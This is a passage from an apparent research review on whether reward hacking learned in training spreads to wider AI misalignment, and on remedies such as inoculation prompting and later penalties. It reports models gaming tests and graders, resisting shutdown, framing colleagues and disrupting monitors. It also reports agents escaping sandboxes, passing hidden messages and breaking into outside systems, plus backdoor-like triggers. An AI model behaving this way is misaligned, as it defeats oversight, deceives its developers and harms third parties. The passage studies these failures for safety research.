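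After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 and three other models exploited the scoring in new settings and tended to pick less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, so the models copied examples of bad behaviour instead of finding it by trial and error. The experiments are good evidence that a trained habit can spread to other settings, but they provide little evidence about whether a missing penalty would have produced the habit.

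### Three loopholes in coding tasks

Anthropic came closer to the full process in 2025, when it reported that models that had learned to cheat in its coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the work exactly because they had neither the environments nor the models' weights. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute published a version with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

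They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. Each environment had the same three loopholes. A model could make every comparison come out as equal, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report so that failures counted as passes. Passing the tests earned the same reward whether or not the model used a loophole, and there was no penalty for cheating.

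The researchers also chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. If honest work succeeds 5% of the time and a loophole always works, using the loophole earns 0.95 more reward on average, so a small penalty for cheating would have made almost no difference.

In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the others, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers had already trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them.

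All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with the prompt, despite the instruction not to, so an instruction that the scoring doesn't enforce evidently does little to deter cheating. With the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Even with the Olmo models, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration, partly by having the models make more attempts at each problem.

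The documents gave the models knowledge of the loopholes but little tendency to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models that had read the documents mentioned the specific loopholes 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the others, but they hardly ever cheated on coding tasks with no hints. The Olmo models cheated regularly only after cheating had earned them reward. So knowledge from an early phase can stay mostly unused until later training rewards its use.

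The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming problems. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the loopholes closed. The table gives the rates of misaligned behaviour for the four runs in which a model learned to cheat from the documents.

| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Other questions about alignment |
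| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The alarming 65% figure comes from one run of the smallest model, and a second run with the same settings gave 39%. Both Olmo models framed a colleague significantly more often than copies trained with the loopholes closed. The overall score gives clear evidence only for the larger Olmo, because the smaller one drifted slightly towards misalignment even without loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, the smaller Olmo framed a colleague much less often, at 18% in its most misaligned runs. The larger Olmo reached 27%, slightly more than with the documents, and the largest GPT-OSS model barely changed.

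Because of a configuration mistake, the researchers also ran some models with both the documents and the prompt. One of these runs produced a small Olmo that framed a colleague in 71% of tests, while the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

Both the reward and the invented documents contributed to the misbehaviour. Training on the documents made the larger Olmo model and the largest GPT-OSS model significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic hadn't found this effect in its own models.

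### Why the wider effects were uneven

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why cheating spread so unevenly. One is that a model can memorise each loophole when there are only three, but when there are many different ones, it may be simpler to learn a general strategy of looking for reward, which could affect more of its behaviour. The *Physics of RL* toy model makes a similar prediction about varied training. If both are right, an exploratory phase with many different rewarded loopholes would be more dangerous than a narrow one.

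They also suspect that the effect depends on how a model understands its own behaviour. A model may have to regard cheating as wrong, and itself as the one cheating, before it moves from doing bad things to being bad in general. Open models often have a weak sense of who they are, and many can't name themselves correctly. Larger models might have stronger moral ideas to react against. The researchers haven't tested any of these explanations.

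Open models may also be less prone to emergent misalignment of any kind. When the researchers repeated Betley and colleagues' training on insecure code with the larger Olmo, its overall misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

The tests may have missed some misalignment. In a few runs, a stronger KL term held the models closer to their starting point. These models still learned to cheat, but more often they reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then used a loophole anyway. They also scored as less misaligned, which could be a real difference or could just mean their reasoning revealed less. A monitor that relied on the models' reasoning would miss some of this cheating.

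Telling a model that it was being evaluated also seemed to improve its behaviour, even more than telling it to act ethically. The researchers aren't confident in this result, because it comes from only two models and the differences were small.

Most of the tests used model copies saved right after cheating had peaked, so the results don't show whether the wider misbehaviour would have survived further training. In several long runs, the model's reward fell to nearly zero, and the model then learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. But the loopholes were still open, so it may simply have learned to cheat from scratch a second time.

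### Learning what the grader wants

Training might also leave a habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This habit is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader then behaves just like one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two kinds of model. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained them further on invented documents about the preferences of various people and systems.

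In one test, some documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others said the reverse. The model then had a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Copy of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
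| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later copy's honesty depended more on the scoring. It wasn't simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the earlier copy when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in smaller matters, such as which style of quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents involved a disagreement between other parties, with no grader, so the later copies hadn't just become easier to influence with documents. However, the size of the trend varied between evaluations, and these are copies of a single model without the safety training a released model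 would have.

Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its habit of acting on beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs shifted behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points in a version of GPT-OSS-120B that other researchers had trained to exploit tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

All of this can happen even when training includes penalties. If editing tests is penalized, a model that does whatever scores well will avoid it wherever it expects the grader to detect it. A penalty could therefore remove one exploit and still leave the model inclined to look for others.

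### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases of agents acting outside the limits of their tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious one. In July, during cybersecurity tests, agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

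The break-in happened in testing, but similar behaviour had started in training. In May and June, agents in training runs found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents sometimes earned reward after getting around the limits of their environments, and that such attempts became more common during one of the runs that contributed to the research model. The overall frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

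The best evidence from the incidents that a habit formed in training and lasted into testing comes from agents that had been leaving each other messages on a shared system. In early July, OpenAI took the system offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Within days, agents found a different way to leave messages. They couldn't have been following the old ones, so the tendency was probably in the weights.

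The difficulty of the tests may also have led the agents to the same idea again. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent without any earlier habit might also look for a way round a task that seems impossible. Comparing these agents with an otherwise identical model trained in properly closed environments would help to separate the effect of habit from that of difficulty. OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced this kind of communication, and that this probably made the idea of leaving messages on the shared system more obvious to the agents during the tests.

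The tendency also depended heavily on the setting. In later tests, the research models' inclination to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This drop required no change to the weights, even though training had apparently reinforced the tendency.

Better monitoring could have stopped the break-in. OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs but not these tests, and it says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, an internal team had already noticed messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. In June, a security alert led staff to the messages, and they decided the test didn't have to stop.

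Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in total (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompt said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environment.

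The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. The incidents differed in too many ways to compare the models fairly, and they don't show that any of the models had a lasting habit. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

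Two further cases came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol twice acted without permission while looking for a way into a simulated network. Neither case alone is strong evidence of what the models had learned in training.

### Training a model on known loopholes

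By the end of August, Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to its incidents. It had frozen its environments for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as exploitable scoring or broken tasks. In some cases, automated monitors had caught a flawed environment earlier, but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

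To test the suspicion, the company chose 80 real environments it knew were exploitable and trained a large model on them. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations.

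This before-and-after comparison is much stronger evidence than the incidents. It suggests that a habit of exploiting scoring can lead to serious misbehaviour in new settings. The 80 environments offered far more variety than Golechha and colleagues' three loopholes, which may be why the effects were more severe. However, Anthropic's model and training also differed in many other ways. Again, the environments rewarded cheating as well as failing to penalize it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the missing penalty.

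### The limits of monitoring

Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree, though simulations cover only the situations their designers thought of.

Records of real use would cover more, but they are useful only if the monitoring behind them is good. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training.

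Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so their review was fairly light. Even so, they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, a clean record is only modest evidence that a model has no bad habits.

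## Whether labelling a phase as permitted keeps its habits inside it

Developers will probably miss some exploitable environments, so several groups have tried a different defence. They tell the model during training that it may use the exploit, hoping it will learn to do so on request and return to honest work once the permission is gone. Animals and children manage a similar separation when they play. Puppies constantly bite each other but rarely do much harm, and a child who pretends to be a bank robber doesn't take up stealing.

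### How animals mark play

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Bateson (1972) describes watching two young monkeys at a San Francisco zoo in 1952. They made the movements of a fight, but both the monkeys and a human onlooker could tell that it wasn't one. Bateson concluded that they must be exchanging signals with the message "this is play". Inside this "frame", as he called it, a nip stands for a bite but doesn't mean what a bite would mean.

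The frame can fail. In the Andaman Islands, two sides made peace by letting each other strike them, but the ceremony turned into a battle if people mistook the ritual blows for real ones. Bateson also noticed that unreal things can have real effects, such as the terror people in a cinema feel when a spear flies out of a 3D screen.

The best-known play signal is the play bow, in which a dog lowers its front legs and keeps its rear in the air. Bekoff connects play signals with Bateson's idea in *The Communication of Play Intention*, and later found that bows were more common around bites with head-shaking, which a partner could easily mistake for an attack. However, Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, describe an earlier study of adult dogs that found no sign that bows clarify ambiguous behaviour. They recorded 136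 bows by 10 dog puppies and 69 by 15 wolf puppies. The dog puppies mostly bowed after a brief pause, and lively play followed. The wolf puppies' bows didn't get their partners playing again.

So animals may use the most recognisable play signal more to invite further play than to label their behaviour as play. They could still tell play from fighting by smaller cues, such as how hard the other animal bites.

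### Pretence and belief

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, describes a problem with pretending that he calls representational abuse. A two-year-old who pretends a banana is a telephone is still learning what bananas and telephones are. If the child learned from pretending as they do from ordinary experience, their idea of a telephone would come to include bananas. They would then be unable to pretend, because they would believe the banana was a telephone.

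This doesn't happen, so Leslie argues that the mind must store pretence in a form cut off from its usual meaning, and proposes a mechanism for this called the decoupler. Friedman and Leslie (2007) describe the debate that followed over whether children rely on an innate concept of pretending, but children keep pretence and reality apart whatever the mechanism is.

Training a language model on requested misbehaviour changes the same weights that produce its ordinary behaviour, and no part of the model is designed to keep the two separate. They will stay separate only if the model learns to distinguish them.

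### Violent games and real aggression

Violent video games are a test of whether the separation holds for aggression, since players rehearse violence for hundreds of hours in a setting they know is pretend. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played violent games more were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers accounted for how aggressive they had been at the start. Exposure one standard deviation above average was associated with later aggression about 0.11 standard deviations above average, or 0.08 with all the available controls.

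In 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and teenagers' aggression. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and the same number of carers. They used official content ratings to measure how violent each game was and carers' ratings to measure aggression, so neither measure depended on the teenagers' own opinions. They also committed to their analysis in advance, which matters because researchers can measure aggression in many ways and report only the one that gives the result they want. But they surveyed everyone only once, so their study is weaker evidence about later effects.

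In 2020, Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 long-term studies and found a correlation of about 0.06 between playing violent games and later aggression, which they attributed largely to weak methods and researchers' expectations. The two sides therefore agree more about the size of the effect than about its cause. Children who are already drawn to violence may choose violent games, and statistical controls only partly correct for this.

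A 2019 experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues avoids this problem. They had fewer than 100 adults play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the peaceful game *The Sims 3*, or nothing for two months. They found no increase in aggression from the violent game, either straight afterwards or two months later. The study was too small to rule out an effect of 0.1, and adults may differ from children.

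If violent games make people more aggressive, the effect is small. This is encouraging for labelling, but there are two reasons to expect a model to carry over more of its habits than players do. First, pressing a button is a different action from hitting someone, whereas a coding agent that edits tests with permission does the same thing it would do to cheat on a real task. Second, players live among people who object to real violence, while a model may get no such correction between its permitted exploits.

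### Inoculation prompting

The usual way to label misbehaviour in training is inoculation prompting. The developer starts the training examples with an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, trains the model on them, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. The researchers next added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested without it, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the trained model answered in Spanish and rarely used capitals.

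Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the method at the same time. They trained models on programs written to pass particular tests without solving the problem. When the training included an instruction to write such programs, the models learned to program but picked up much less of the cheating.

Both groups explain the effect in terms of how much the training examples differ from what the model would already do. When a model with the simple policy described earlier learns from an example by imitation, the logit of the demonstrated behaviour rises by

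step size × (1 − π(a))

where π(a) is the behaviour's current probability. Suppose the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction cuts the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. Capitals are still unlikely, so they get almost the full push. The instruction has made Spanish unsurprising, and the model has little left to learn about it.

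Some of the experiments support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it afterwards. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then protected as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar instruction using Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

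The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three training datasets, including one that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The rate of misaligned answers fell sharply in all three. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar fall, from about 7% to 0.3% or less, in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

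The narrow habits survived, however. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code when nobody had asked for it, perhaps because the instruction described general malice rather than insecure code. A coding agent inoculated in this way might lose its wider malice but keep editing tests. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that after inoculation against agreeing with users' false claims, models rarely went on to give the correct answer.

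Wichers and colleagues also point out that developers need to know in advance which behaviour they want to suppress. That is a serious limitation for an exploratory phase, which is meant to let the model find things nobody expected.

### Playing a bully

Anthropic offers a different explanation, based on what the behaviour implies about the character the model is playing. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training because predicting text requires it. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

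Anthropic's *The persona selection model* holds that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have given it. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who writes flawed code because the customer asked for it is just following instructions. The paper likens this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

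Anthropic is confident that the model explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but isn't sure that the explanation is complete, since post-training might also give the system goals that don't belong to any character. It also isn't sure the explanation will last, because longer post-training could make models less like characters.

The comparison with the school play doesn't fit all of the evidence. An instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't make insecure code innocent, but it still works. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of that project has dropped the original idea that the instruction makes bad behaviour count as obedience. The member now thinks it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen the bad character. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) offers similar evidence. It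 replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights that supply the unwanted trait during training. These weights give no permission or explanation, but they still suppress the trait.

If the label works by granting permission, telling a model that nothing it does in an exploratory phase will be penalized should offer some protection. This may do very little if the label works by bringing out the behaviour, because a general permission doesn't make any particular exploit more likely. The evidence so far favours the second explanation, though both could be partly right.

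In reinforcement learning, the instruction can speed up learning of the exploit, because it makes a rare exploit common and policy-gradient updates reinforce common behaviour faster. If every attempt uses the exploit, all the scores are equal and the update is zero, which is the desired result. How the model behaves without the instruction depends on whether the habit stays tied to it.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

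Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how well habits stay tied to their labels. They studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing bad training data with good, training on good data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three worked on the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then made the questions resemble the training data.

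| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Reminder of the training | Misaligned answers with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes, of which 20% used fish and contained poison | GPT-4o | 0% | A mention of fishing or the sea | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | A request to format the answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
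| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | The same | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | The same | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | A mention of preparing a class | 7.1% |

With the reminder present, the models gave the same broad range of harmful answers as models with no remedy, and these answers weren't confined to fish or code.

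Mixing in good data hid the misalignment more than it reduced it. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the reminder rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%. Even a 5% share produced some misalignment. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share, so a developer can't safely assume that slightly reducing the bad data will lower the risk.

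Later training on good data did much better. When the reminder was present, 0.41% of answers were misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the reminder, but only about ten answers out of 2,400. Some misalignment remained, but calling it intact would overstate the result.

The teaching example is the closest of the five to a permitted phase, because the users openly asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. Earlier tests had found no misalignment in models trained this way, but it appeared in GPT-4.1 when the questions mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%, so not every model shows it clearly.

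### Triggers nobody would expect

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness, with less obvious triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", up to 31% of the time depending on the instruction. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

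In another experiment, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, with 3,000 ordinary ones. The inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their name in the unusual format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with the instruction and tested without it, four never did and three more did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, so in that setting the label made the behaviour stronger than training without a label did.

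An instruction to do the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", at rates from 0% to 90% across training runs. The models seem to have linked the behaviour to some of the words in the instruction rather than to their meaning. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only close copies of it brought the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as a general rule.

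An instruction's wording doesn't reliably show whether it will restore the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that an instruction is more likely to do so if it puts the network into an internal state like the one the original instruction produced. Developers could use this to search for triggers if they know the original instruction. With mixed data, there may be no such instruction, and possibly nobody knows that the bad examples exist.

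### The model's own answers and reasoning

Anthropic has reported much better results. Dubiński and colleagues note that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's 2025 experiments in its own coding environments, and that the company began using it to train Claude. Unlike in most of the experiments above, the models learned from their own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training, and wrote out their reasoning before answering.

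Dubiński and colleagues tested these differences with wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Similar and opposite instructions no longer affected the model trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

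To test the effect of reasoning, they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's wrong answers. With the instruction restored, the rate was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning and 3.1% when the data included its reasoning, which typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. Most of that fall may have had little to do with the explanations, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it.

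These experiments all used small-scale imitation, and the on-policy data only approximates reinforcement learning. Anthropic also measured the 75% to 90% reduction without the training instruction, so it didn't test what would happen if part of a user's request resembled that instruction. The behaviour itself may be another difference. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation is weaker when a model already strongly associates the behaviour with evil, and gaming a test is much milder than impersonating Hitler.

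### Making the boundary clearer

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the apparent success of inoculation does not depend on the instruction's meaning. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can tie everything it learns to that sentence. In some of the seven set-ups, training with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed what the model had learned. The wanted habits tended to disappear along with the unwanted ones.

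They tried rewording the instruction thousands of times so that the model couldn't learn to respond to only one sentence. This usually restored the wanted habit, but in most cases it also brought back the unwanted one. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

A better approach may be to show the model which instructions permit the unwanted habit and which don't. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the training examples. Those that might contain the unwanted habit get the inoculation instruction. Clearly safe ones get a variety of others, including ordinary instructions, unrelated sentences and negated versions of the inoculation instruction. The model therefore sees the wanted habit under every kind of instruction, but doesn't see the unwanted one under wording that only resembles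 the inoculation instruction.

The safe examples were only 5% of the original data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. On average across five set-ups, the unwanted habit then appeared under unrelated or similar instructions no more often than in models trained only on safe data. Mistakenly treating bad examples as safe brought the unwanted habit back, but treating safe examples as suspect did little harm.

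The original instruction still triggers the habit under this method. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could weaken this effect by pairing the instruction with some safe answers. They could also add a password to the instruction, so that most of the habit depends on a word the developer can block.

Gautam and Shah (2026) used consistency training to try to stop the instruction from triggering misaligned answers. They asked an inoculated model about 200 questions without the instruction, recorded its good answers, and then trained it to give those answers with the instruction present. They tested this on three models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. With the instruction present, the models' rates of misaligned answers fell from 28.9–40.4% to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary examples instead reduced the rates only partly, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the fall.

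The repair also worked for most of the 17 other instructions tested, including rewordings of the original. For models trained on bad medical or financial advice, it was less effective against an outright instruction to be malicious and evil. It also requires a known instruction to start from, which developers have if they used inoculation prompting but not if they trained on bad data by accident.

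Moving the label to an earlier stage of training doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark a quarantined environment. Every instruction that contained the word raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent it. The extra weights in *Inoculation Adapters* caused substantially fewer unexpected triggers than instructions did, though a variant that kept more of the wanted habits lost some of this advantage.

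For the coding agent, these results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on the label alone. It would be safer to mix in ordinary repair jobs, some without the label and some with a notice that the exploratory rules don't apply, and to reward only honest repairs in both. Nobody has tested this on a whole exploratory phase. Later tests should also include prompts that resemble the phase, because these could bring out a habit that doesn't show up on ordinary jobs.

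### Exploring motives

Labelling a phase as permitted might also affect a model's motives. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), Maxime Riché and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning explores motives as well as actions. They define motives as features inside the network that describe the character more than the situation and influence how behaviour carries over. They don't claim that models have feelings or desires.

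As in Geodesic's toy model, different motives can lead to the same action and earn the same reward. One coding agent might alter a test because it is trying to help and finds the environment confusing, while another might do so because it has spotted an exploit. Training reinforces whichever motive accompanied the action.

Riché and colleagues see this as an opportunity. Stopping a model from using a rewarded exploit lowers its reward, but changing the motive behind the exploit does not, so training should be less likely to undo the change. Developers could change motives by giving instructions, discarding attempts with bad reasoning, or giving the model a way to report a task that it could cheat on. They think developers have little commercial reason to do this, because a model that finds good actions is useful whatever its motives. Because motives can change without lowering reward, a capable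 model could also steer its own training towards motives it already has.

They acknowledge that no existing result separates the effect of motives from the effects of actions or of inoculation itself. They also note that strong training might teach a model to describe its motives favourably while something else drives its behaviour, much as people rationalise. Changing what a model writes about itself may therefore leave the real causes of its behaviour unchanged. A model's view of itself may also have little influence on how it generalises, or long reinforcement learning may produce behaviour that doesn't come from any character.

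An experiment could address the first of these gaps by changing only the reasoning and keeping the actions the same. Two copies of the coding agent could train on identical test edits, one with reasoning that treats the edit as requested and the other with reasoning that treats it as a clever way to cheat. If only the second copy cheated elsewhere, the motive would explain the difference. Dubiński and colleagues ran a fairly similar comparison, using the same wrong answers with and without their reasoning, which took the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. However, none of that reasoning expressed a bad motive.

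## Whether later training removes what the early phase taught

If an exploratory phase leaves the coding agent with a habit of editing tests, its developer can penalize the edits until they stop. This might erase the habit, making the agent like one that never had it, or only suppress it, so that it stays in the weights but rarely shows. The two outcomes can look identical when the developer checks the agent.

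A suppressed habit, unlike one that was removed, may return when the penalty stops or when the agent goes back to the setting where it learned the habit. The agent may also relearn it unusually fast. For example, editing tests might start to earn reward again. If the corrected agent resumes the habit after 50 updates, while an otherwise identical agent that skipped the exploratory phase takes 500 to learn it, part of the habit had survived.

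The simple policy described earlier, with one logit for each behaviour, can't represent a suppressed habit, because two such policies that edit the tests equally often are identical, whatever their histories. A neural network has far more weights than behaviours, so two networks can act alike on one set of prompts and still differ on others, or in how easily further training changes them.

The simple policy does show why a correction tends to stop before it is complete. The penalty has less effect as the edits become rarer. Once the agent edits the tests in only 0.1% of attempts, about 99.6% of groups of four attempts contain no edit, so there is almost nothing left to penalize.

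### Punished rats that start again

Psychologists ran into the same problem with rats in the 1940s. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) looks back on an experiment from a 1944 monograph in which he trained rats to press a bar for food, some for one hour and others for five. He then stopped the food and, for 40 minutes, gave some of the rats an electric shock for every press. Over the next four days, pressing brought neither food nor shocks.

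The shocks suppressed pressing, but it increased again once they stopped, even though the rats still got no food. Punished rats with one hour of training caught up with unpunished rats that had trained for the same time, and those with five hours overtook that unpunished group. This suggests that a longer-practised habit recovers better. It doesn't mean that punishment strengthened the habit, because the unpunished rats had only one hour of training.

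Another experiment helps explain the recovery. After ten minutes of punishment, Estes put some rats back in the box for two hours with the bar removed. When the bar returned, these rats recovered much faster than rats that had stayed out of the box. They had apparently learned to fear the box, then lost the fear when nothing bad happened there. But a long period of severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely.

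The recovery may also have happened because the shocks had become a signal that there was no food, so their absence suggested the food was back. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested this explanation with three groups of rats. They found some evidence for it in one group, but the other changes seemed to come from the shocks being unpleasant. They accept that the effects of punishment are often temporary, but don't think this makes punishment a fundamentally different process from reward.

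In 2015, Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers showed that a change of place can also bring punished behaviour back. Rats learned to press a lever for food in one box. In a second box, with a different look and smell, pressing still produced food but sometimes a brief shock as well, and the rats soon pressed much less. They pressed more again when they returned to the first box, and also when they were put in a third box where they had never been shocked.

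In another version of the experiment, the rats learned one response in each box, and Bouton and Schepers punished each response only in the other box. Each response then came back only in the box where the rats had learned it. General fear of a box would have weakened both responses there, so fear of the second box alone doesn't explain the results. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) describes the same kind of return in rats that pressed for alcohol or cocaine, and compares it to former drug users relapsing in places where they used to take drugs.

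Withholding the food, which psychologists call extinction, doesn't erase the habit either. According to Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the animal only learns to hold back in a particular setting. Even the details of the response can survive. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, only the middle lever in a row gave food, so the rats mostly pressed that lever and its neighbours. Their presses became more scattered when the food stopped. The old pattern briefly returned when the rats went back to the original setting.

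Bouton's laboratory later compared punishment and extinction directly. Pressing returned to about the same extent after either one, both in the old box and after a week's break. But when the food came back, the rats that had undergone extinction relearned to press faster than they had first learned, while the punished rats did not. So a habit that isn't relearned faster may still have been suppressed rather than erased.

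The likely reason is that the punished rats had practised holding back while food was available, and the rats in the extinction group had not. Closing a loophole is like extinction, because the coding agent is no longer rewarded for editing the tests. Penalizing the edits while the loophole still works is more like punishment, and may better prepare the agent for the next environment with a loophole. The comparison is loose, since a numerical penalty involves no pain or fear, but a developer could easily test whether it holds.

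### Networks that can't recover from a bad start

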